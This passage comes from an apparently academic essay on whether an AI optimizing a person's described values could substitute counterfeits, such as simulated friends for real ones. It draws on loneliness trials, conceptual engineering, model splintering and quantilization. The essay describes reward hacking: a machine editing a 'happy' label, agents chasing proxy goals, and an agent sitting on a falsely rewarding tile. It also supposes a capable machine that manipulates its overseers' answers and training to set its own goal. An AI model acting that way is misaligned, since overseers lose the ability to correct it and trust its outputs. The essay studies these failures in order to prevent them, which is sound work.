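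A two-week trial was less favourable to the chatbot. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Yet the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood more than journaling did (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

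The same experiment therefore supports different verdicts, depending on what Ruth's score $\phi$ measures. If it measured the empathy she received, the chatbot would fill the role better than another student. If it measured her mood after a chat, the two would fill it about equally well. If it measured her loneliness two weeks later, the chatbot would fill it no better than a diary.

Li suggests that the students missed the chance to give support, since they showed less empathy to the chatbot than to each other. If so, a description that mentions only what a friend does for Ruth leaves out part of what friendship does for her. There are other possible explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end. *AI Companions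 as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with.

In the largest trial, which had 12,365 participants, talking to an AI did harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those who talked to the AI rated the conversations as pleasant, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. But they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. A trial this large can detect very small effects, so the harm may have been small even though the results all point the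 same way.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using it is better than not using it. People who talked for longer each day ended up slightly lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03) and socialized less (−0.05), even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

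The same doubt applies to surveys of ordinary users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with different personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. Because the researchers measured all three at the same time, they can't tell which came first.

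Someone can also become attached to a chatbot without benefiting from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. If Ruth described a friend as someone she would be sad to lose, such a chatbot might fit that description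 better each week even though she enjoyed it less.

The longer trials therefore cast doubt on the third premise of the substitutability objection when the substitute is a present-day chatbot and the role is lasting relief from loneliness. A better chatbot might provide that relief and remove the doubt. Even then, because loneliness is a feeling, its absence would not show that anyone cared about Ruth. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. That sense is different from actually being known, and the trials can measure only the sense.

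### Adding contact with reality

Nozick's answer to the experience machine suggests that Ruth should add contact with reality to the role. This excludes the machine and a pill that makes her feel remembered when nobody remembers her. It would also exclude the pretended love in the deceived businessman's case, since he wanted his wife's love to be real. But it doesn't exclude a chatbot that Ruth knows is a chatbot, since she is exchanging messages with a real program and has no false beliefs about it. To exclude the chatbot, she has to require contact with someone who cares about her, so her description of the role must again include another mind.

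She also has to decide how contact should affect the score. Suppose each letter scores 1 for the feeling it gives her, plus $c$ if a person wrote it. At her earlier prices, 100 units of resources buy five letters from Tom or a hundred simulated ones. An optimizer will buy Tom's only if

$$5(1+c)>100,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c>19$$

Contact therefore has to be worth more than 19 times as much as the feeling.

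Ruth could instead multiply the total feeling by the number of real letters, so that a life without real letters scores zero. If she buys $a$ of Tom's letters and spends the rest on simulated ones, the score is

$$a(100-19a)$$

The best whole number is 3, which gives her three letters from Tom, forty simulated ones and a score of 129. She now has some real contact with Tom, but most of the letters she gets are still simulated.

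To exclude simulated letters altogether, she can apply the condition to each letter separately and give any letter without an author a score of zero, however cheering it is. She would then buy five letters from Tom. But if no real correspondent were available, a simulated letter and no letter would both score zero, even if she would much prefer the simulated one. Most of Weijers's participants preferred simulated friends when their real ones were unavailable. A strict condition ignores such preferences, but loosening it lets an optimizer buy large numbers of simulated letters.

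### Tying the role to whatever filled it

Another repair borrows from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's theory of reference. People used the word "water" for the liquid in rivers and rain long before they knew its composition. On this theory, the word has always referred to whatever that liquid is, which turned out to be H₂O. A different liquid that looked, tasted and quenched thirst the same way wouldn't be water. The role helps us pick out the substance, but filling the role isn't enough to make something water. Chalmers uses the role of space in a similar way.

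Ruth could use the role of Tom's letters to find out what made her feel remembered, and then value that. If it was a man who remembered her, a simulated letter doesn't qualify, just as the other liquid doesn't. This repair rejects the objection's second premise, because how well something fills the role is no longer all that counts. It also brings the method close to composition-based rescue, since Ruth keeps valuing the original under a better description.

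But Ruth may want to extend the value to other things of the same kind as Tom, and he belongs to many kinds. He is a human being, a person who remembers her and someone who sends cheerful letters. Chemists can identify an obvious kind for water, but Ruth can't use any science to find out which of Tom's kinds matters. She again has to choose between a loose description and a strict one.

The repair is less reliable when nothing filled the role as Ruth had understood it. Suppose again that a company invented Tom and its employee Mara wrote his letters. If the role was to be a man called Tom who remembered Ruth, nobody filled it, so the value has nothing to carry over to. If the role was only to make Ruth feel remembered, Mara filled it, and Ruth may be glad to go on writing to her. But if a program had written every letter, the program would have filled that role. The repair would then count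 the program as the original, because tying the role to whatever actually filled it excludes only counterfeits introduced later.

### Are there natural categories to rely on?

Ruth might not need a complete description if "friend" names a natural category that she can point to. Sotala and John Wentworth, who studies how different minds might arrive at the same abstractions, discussed this possibility online.

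Sotala thinks concepts depend on the task. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists took it for an emergency port, even though the island is sometimes imaginary. Sotala also cites the law of airspace, where people redefined land ownership to allow for air travel.

Wentworth replied that what we value affects which concepts we use, but not which concepts are available. Aliens who didn't care about anything on Earth's surface might have no concept of a tree, but there is no natural concept that differs only slightly from "tree". On his view, the airspace case didn't involve a change in a natural concept. People are bad at defining their natural concepts exactly, and the old legal definition was a proxy that failed when aircraft arrived. If friendship works the same way, a bad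 description of it may be a fault in Ruth's wording, which she can correct by going back to the concept.

Another participant doubted that concepts are so sharply separated. If you compress a picture of a dog to 100 colours with as little error as possible, the best set of colours changes slightly with the dog, the camera angle or the measure of error. Concepts might likewise vary continuously with a person's values, senses and experience. Wentworth answered with the example of sorting scattered points into groups. Different methods draw slightly different boundaries, but they tend to find six groups, or three, or two, with no continuous range of groupings in between.

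This is a good answer about small variations, but it doesn't fix Ruth's description. If the same points can form six groups or two, she still has to decide how finely to divide them. "Company that responds to what she says" and "another mind that cares about her" could both be natural categories. Wentworth accepts that values help determine which available concept someone uses, so Ruth needs to know what she values before she can choose between them.

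Ruth's past experience may not settle it either. Until recently, anyone who could hold a sympathetic conversation also had a mind. The friends from whom she learned the concept of friendship had both features, so those examples don't show which one made them friends.

### Revising a concept on purpose

Philosophers face a similar problem in *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate evaluation and revision of concepts. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) traces one part of it to P. F. Strawson, who warned in 1963 that someone who revises a concept may change the subject. The new concept then doesn't help with the questions that made people interested in the old one. Sally Haslanger, Jennifer Nado and Amie Thomasson have answered that a revised concept is still about the same subject if it has the same function.

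Different concepts can share a function. The concept of the Sabbath and the concept of a statutory day off may both ensure that people rest once a week, yet someone who asks whether today is the Sabbath is not asking whether it is a statutory day off. Suppose a company proposes that a friend is anything that regularly listens and replies kindly. If the old concept helped people feel less lonely, the new one might too. But if Ruth asks whether she has any friends, the company doesn't answer her question by saying she has three because she uses three chatbots.

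A defender could say that relief from loneliness was not the right function. But Queloz, drawing on Herman Cappelen, points out that a concept has countless effects that vary by situation, and picking one as its function can seem arbitrary. We could avoid this problem by saying that the function of the concept "friend" is to let us think and talk about friends, but that would be uninformative. The defender therefore faces a choice like Ruth's, between an informative description that may pick out the wrong effect and a perfectly safe one that gives no help in finding a replacement.

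One popular solution is to treat concepts as some philosophers of biology treat organs, and say that a concept's function is whatever past effect helped it survive. Queloz objects that we may not want that effect to continue. Some concepts may have spread because they helped keep an oppressive regime in power, and the regime's critics have no reason to design new concepts that do this better.

The objection is part of what he calls the *authority problem*, which is to explain why people should let a new or revised concept guide their thought and conduct. Greater precision isn't enough to give a concept that authority. As Wittgenstein remarked, someone who asks for a bread knife won't thank you for giving them a razor blade just because it is sharper. The company's definition of a friend is precise enough for an engineer to count Ruth's friends from her message logs, but that precision gives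 Ruth no reason to adopt the definition.

Queloz illustrates the problem with a dispute over liberty. Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could not conflict with equality. Bernard Williams replied that people care about liberty largely because they don't want to be in someone else's power, and a new definition won't stop them caring about that. Queloz argues that the values should be able to conflict because people's concerns conflict.

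He proposes defining a concept's function by the concerns its users have now and would still endorse on critical reflection. A concept has a function for them if using it tends to produce an effect that helps to satisfy one of those concerns, and this also gives them a reason to use it. He doesn't require the subject to stay the same in every case, because some concerns aren't about getting a question answered, and a concept that changes the subject might serve those concerns well.

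This suits the substitutability objection, because whether a substitute is acceptable then depends on Ruth's concerns. If she wants someone to care what happens to her, the company's concept of a friend would lead her to things that can't satisfy that concern, so she has good reason to reject it. If she only wants to be less bored in the evenings, the concept may serve her well.

Queloz's account works best when the concept has to change but the concern stays the same. Landowners could accept a new definition of their property because they still wanted to use their land. The believer who has lost her faith is in a harder position. The account can help her choose a concept once she knows whether she wanted relief from guilt, forgiveness from the people she had wronged, or forgiveness that only God could give, but she may never have had to distinguish these while she still believed.

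## Can limits on the choice of substitutes help where the description fails?

Ruth's best description of the role of Tom's letters may still leave something out. She could keep that description and limit what a machine may do with it.

### Asking what she would approve of

Sotala's rule against rewriting people's brains is a limit on the choice of substitutes. The machine has to judge its own actions by the values it has learned from Ruth. Sotala takes this idea partly from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's work on agents that do what their users would approve of.

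This approval test uses the values Ruth has now, because after an operation on her brain she would be delighted with the result, and a machine that consulted her future self would go ahead. The test also blocks substitutes that depend on deceiving her, such as simulated letters signed by Tom, since she dislikes being fooled. But it may block a good replacement too. When Ruth first learns that a company invented Tom, she may want nothing more to do with anyone who worked there. Mara's letters would then fail the test, although Ruth might have come to treasure them.

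In an ontological crisis, the test may give no answer. If Ruth valued Tom's writing to her, that value neither supports nor rules out letters that a company openly sells as simulations. The machine can supply those letters if it may do anything her values don't rule out. But if it may do only what her values support, it might not be able to bring her Mara's letters either.

In doubtful cases, Sotala would let the machine choose by the reward it expects Ruth to get, which favours the simulations. He adds that her existing values should guide this estimate, but in a crisis those values may be in doubt. He would also let the machine nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy, if her present values allow it. Because simulated letters are easy to produce, a wish to feel remembered is easier to satisfy than a wish for somebody to remember her.

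The machine also has to learn what Ruth approves of. Her verdicts on hundreds of real letters could teach it that she approves of letters from Tom, or that she approves of letters she believes are from Tom. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that even if every label in training is correct, an agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label its human engineer would give. Both policies do equally well in training and differ only in new situations.

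### When real and simulated friends come apart

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes a machine that gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. The machine then learns to change the text, and can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy". The face and the word had always agreed, so past rewards don't determine which of them matters. Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, and he wants the machine to keep both possibilities open.

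*Concept extrapolation* is the ability to extend a concept safely from the context that defined it to a more general one (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023, *Concept Extrapolation*). Sometimes only one extension is plausible. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. But Armstrong says that the everyday idea of a hot day can be extended directly in at least two ways, to the physicist's temperature or to the sensation of heat. Someone who drinks brandy in a cold house feels heat even though the temperature is low.

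In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he sketches how a machine could notice the problem. Let $R$ be the reward that people have assigned to a set of known cases, and let $r$ be a candidate for extending it to new ones. Each candidate gets a weight

$$f(r)=\exp\big(-d(r,R)-c(r)\big)$$

where $d$ measures how far $r$ departs from $R$ on the known cases and $c$ measures how complicated $r$ is. Let $m(r)$ be the most the machine could expect to achieve if it pursued $r$ alone. The disagreement between the candidates is then

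$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r)-m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

The first term adds up what the machine could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately. The second is the most it could achieve with a single plan for the weighted mixture of candidates. The difference between them is zero if one plan is best for every candidate. When the difference exceeds some threshold, the machine should become cautious or ask for advice.

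Suppose the machine has two candidates for what Ruth values, each with a weight of one half. One counts letters from people who remember her, and the other counts letters that make her feel remembered. While only Tom's letters are for sale, her 100 units of resources buy five, both candidates score 5, and the disagreement is zero. Once simulated letters go on sale, the highest possible score is still 5 on the first candidate but rises to 100 on the second, for an average of 52.5. The best plan for the mixture, buying a hundred simulated letters, scores 50, so the disagreement is $52.5-50=2.5$.

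The disagreement looks small only because the second candidate produces much larger numbers. If we rescale both so that each can reach at most 1, the disagreement is 0.475, close to the highest value possible with two equal weights. Whether the machine detects the problem therefore depends on the choice of scale, which the formula doesn't specify.

A cautious machine could choose the plan whose lowest score is highest. It would buy five of Tom's letters, which score 5 on both candidates. Armstrong also suggests adding the logarithms of the scores. For Ruth, this is equivalent to multiplying the total feeling by the number of real letters, which again gives her three letters from Tom and forty simulated ones. He calls such combinations a placeholder, not a full method, and concedes that they don't work well when the candidates are opposed. Caution also doesn't help if no real correspondent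 is available, because every plan then scores zero on the first candidate.

A cautious plan can also exclude a new friend. All the letters that cheered Ruth came from someone called Tom, so "letters from Tom" fits every known case. If the machine keeps that as a candidate description, a cautious plan won't replace him with anyone else.

The machine could ask Ruth whether she would want a letter that nobody had written. Armstrong regards asking as a stopgap, because a more capable machine could predict her answer to each possible question and in effect choose its own goal. He suggests training the machine to recognize manipulative questions from labelled examples, but expects that it could eventually influence that training too.

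He thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing it from the list. If a machine learns from videos of happy people, the goal of producing such videos fits its training perfectly, while the goal of making people happy fits slightly less well. He believes a machine with a good model of the world would still find the second goal, but he has not proved it. He also sees about a 40 per cent chance of finding a formula that defines wireheading clearly enough to exclude it. Even that formula might not exclude simulated letters, because Ruth can receive them without anyone tampering with a reward.

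Armstrong says that in practice, machine-learning methods often produce only one candidate. His example is CoinRun, a computer game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. The agents learned to go right, and ignored the coin if it was somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies cases where situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy are rare in training but common in later use. It proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case regret, which is their largest shortfall from the best possible result. A situation where the proxy does badly then matters even if it is rare. But someone still has to score that situation by the true goal, and nobody can do this for Ruth until she knows what she wants from a simulated friend.

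### Why present concepts are not enough

Some researchers hope to avoid learning people's values. They would train a machine to answer factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and let people use the answers to judge its plans. Robert Miles argues in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that this approach fails in sufficiently strange situations. When people meet something new, they change their concepts in ways that depend on what they value. A machine that has learned only from factual questions has no information about those values, so it can't predict the changes.

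Suppose Ruth and a neighbour have always agreed about who is a friend. Ruth wants somebody to care about her, and the neighbour wants company in the evenings. When they meet their first convincing chatbot, he may call it a friend and she may not. No one could have predicted this disagreement from their earlier answers.

Armstrong gives a more serious example. People with anterograde amnesia can't form new memories, and we could decide that they don't have true happiness because they lack the usual continuity of experience. That decision matters little if happiness is only a descriptive term, but it would leave a machine whose goal is to make people happy free to sacrifice the happiness of people with this condition.

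Miles's argument is not a proof, but even Wentworth accepts that values affect which of the available concepts people use. To extend Ruth's concept of a friend to new cases, a machine therefore needs information about what she would want in those cases, as well as what she has called a friend so far.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary options

The last limit can be applied without finding the mistake in the description. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilization* in a paper presented in 2016. The machine starts from a *base distribution*, which might list the actions people ordinarily take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and chooses from it at random.

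Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of option $a$. Within the top fraction, the machine divides each probability by $q$ so that they again add up to 1, and everything else gets zero. (An option that straddles the boundary gets less.) The probability $Q(a)$ that the machine chooses $a$ is therefore at most $D(a)/q$. If $h(a)$ is the harm that $a$ would do, and harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

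With $q=0.1$, the machine does on average at most ten times as much harm as someone who picks from the base distribution without looking at the scores. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or why the scores don't reflect it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

Suppose the 1,000 fillers from before are equally likely and include one counterfeit, which scores highest. A machine with $q=0.1$ chooses among the top 100, so it picks the counterfeit 1 per cent of the time. The table shows how the result changes with $q$ if the genuine fillers again have values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

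| $q$ | Fillers it chooses from | Chance of the counterfeit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 45 | 2.2% | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

A machine made safe this way usually passes over the best genuine filler, which is worth almost 1. The best setting in the table is 0.045, but Ruth can see only the scores, and the average score keeps rising as $q$ falls. *Embedded Agency* describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, until the machine fails, possibly without warning.

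Quantilization limits how often the machine chooses substitutes that are rare in the base distribution, whether they are good or bad. Suppose letters from Mara are one option in a thousand, and Ruth would value them more than anything else available. With $q=0.1$, the machine would choose them at most 1 per cent of the time, the same limit that applies to the counterfeit.

A quantilizer gives little protection against a bad substitute that is already common. If a top-scoring counterfeit makes up a share $s$ of the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability $s/q$, or always if $s$ is larger than $q$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the output with the highest reward is the least acceptable and has a base probability of 2 per cent. Average acceptability in the example is 0.74 without optimization and 0.4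 with full optimization. With $q=0.1$, a quantilizer would choose the bad output a fifth of the time, and average acceptability would be 0.80. With $q=0.02$, it would always choose the bad output. Similarly, if a tenth of lonely people already turned to chatbots, and chatbots scored highest, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would recommend only chatbots.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same weakness in a related method that limits how far a system's choices can move from where they began. In a small example where the true reward starts at 0.3085, the method raises it to 0.603 when the faulty score overrates rare outputs, but can lower it to about 0.042 when the score overrates an output that is already common.

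The idea has worked in simple experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested it on a grid with some tiles worth 0.9 and one that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward but much more true reward, though its results varied more. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with optimizers and with programs that imitated human players. The quantilizers beat the optimizers by the true measure on all three tasks. They clearly beat the imitators only at making a simulated robot hop, and only at $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than the imitators on the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball.

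Carey also shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how much better an option can be than its score. Ruth's description leaves out a good, contact with a real person, rather than a harm. She can still use the bound if she treats the lack of an author as a harm of fixed size and if letters without authors are rare in the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends this kind of assumption by arguing that people may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is reasonable for a skill someone has practised for years, but less so for a product that came out last month.

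*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of unfamiliar answers before choosing the best of several. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the learned reward is wrong only about unfamiliar features. The penalty would count against a strange new drug, but also against a new hobby that Ruth might love. It might not count against a simulated letter, because an engineer would have made the letter as much like Tom's as possible.

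Small risks also add up. If Ruth's machine made a hundred independent choices, each with a 1 per cent risk of picking the counterfeit, it would have a 63 per cent chance of picking it at least once. And *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build its successors as quantilizers.

In an ontological crisis, it may also be unclear which options are ordinary. Many people have lost their faith, so a machine helping the believer could draw on what they usually did next, which probably includes joining a choir, making peace with a sister and praying anyway. Someone who discovers that her friends are mindless parts of a simulation has no such predecessors. The machine could only draw on what people do when their friends die or turn out to be false, and would have to decide which of these her situation resembled.
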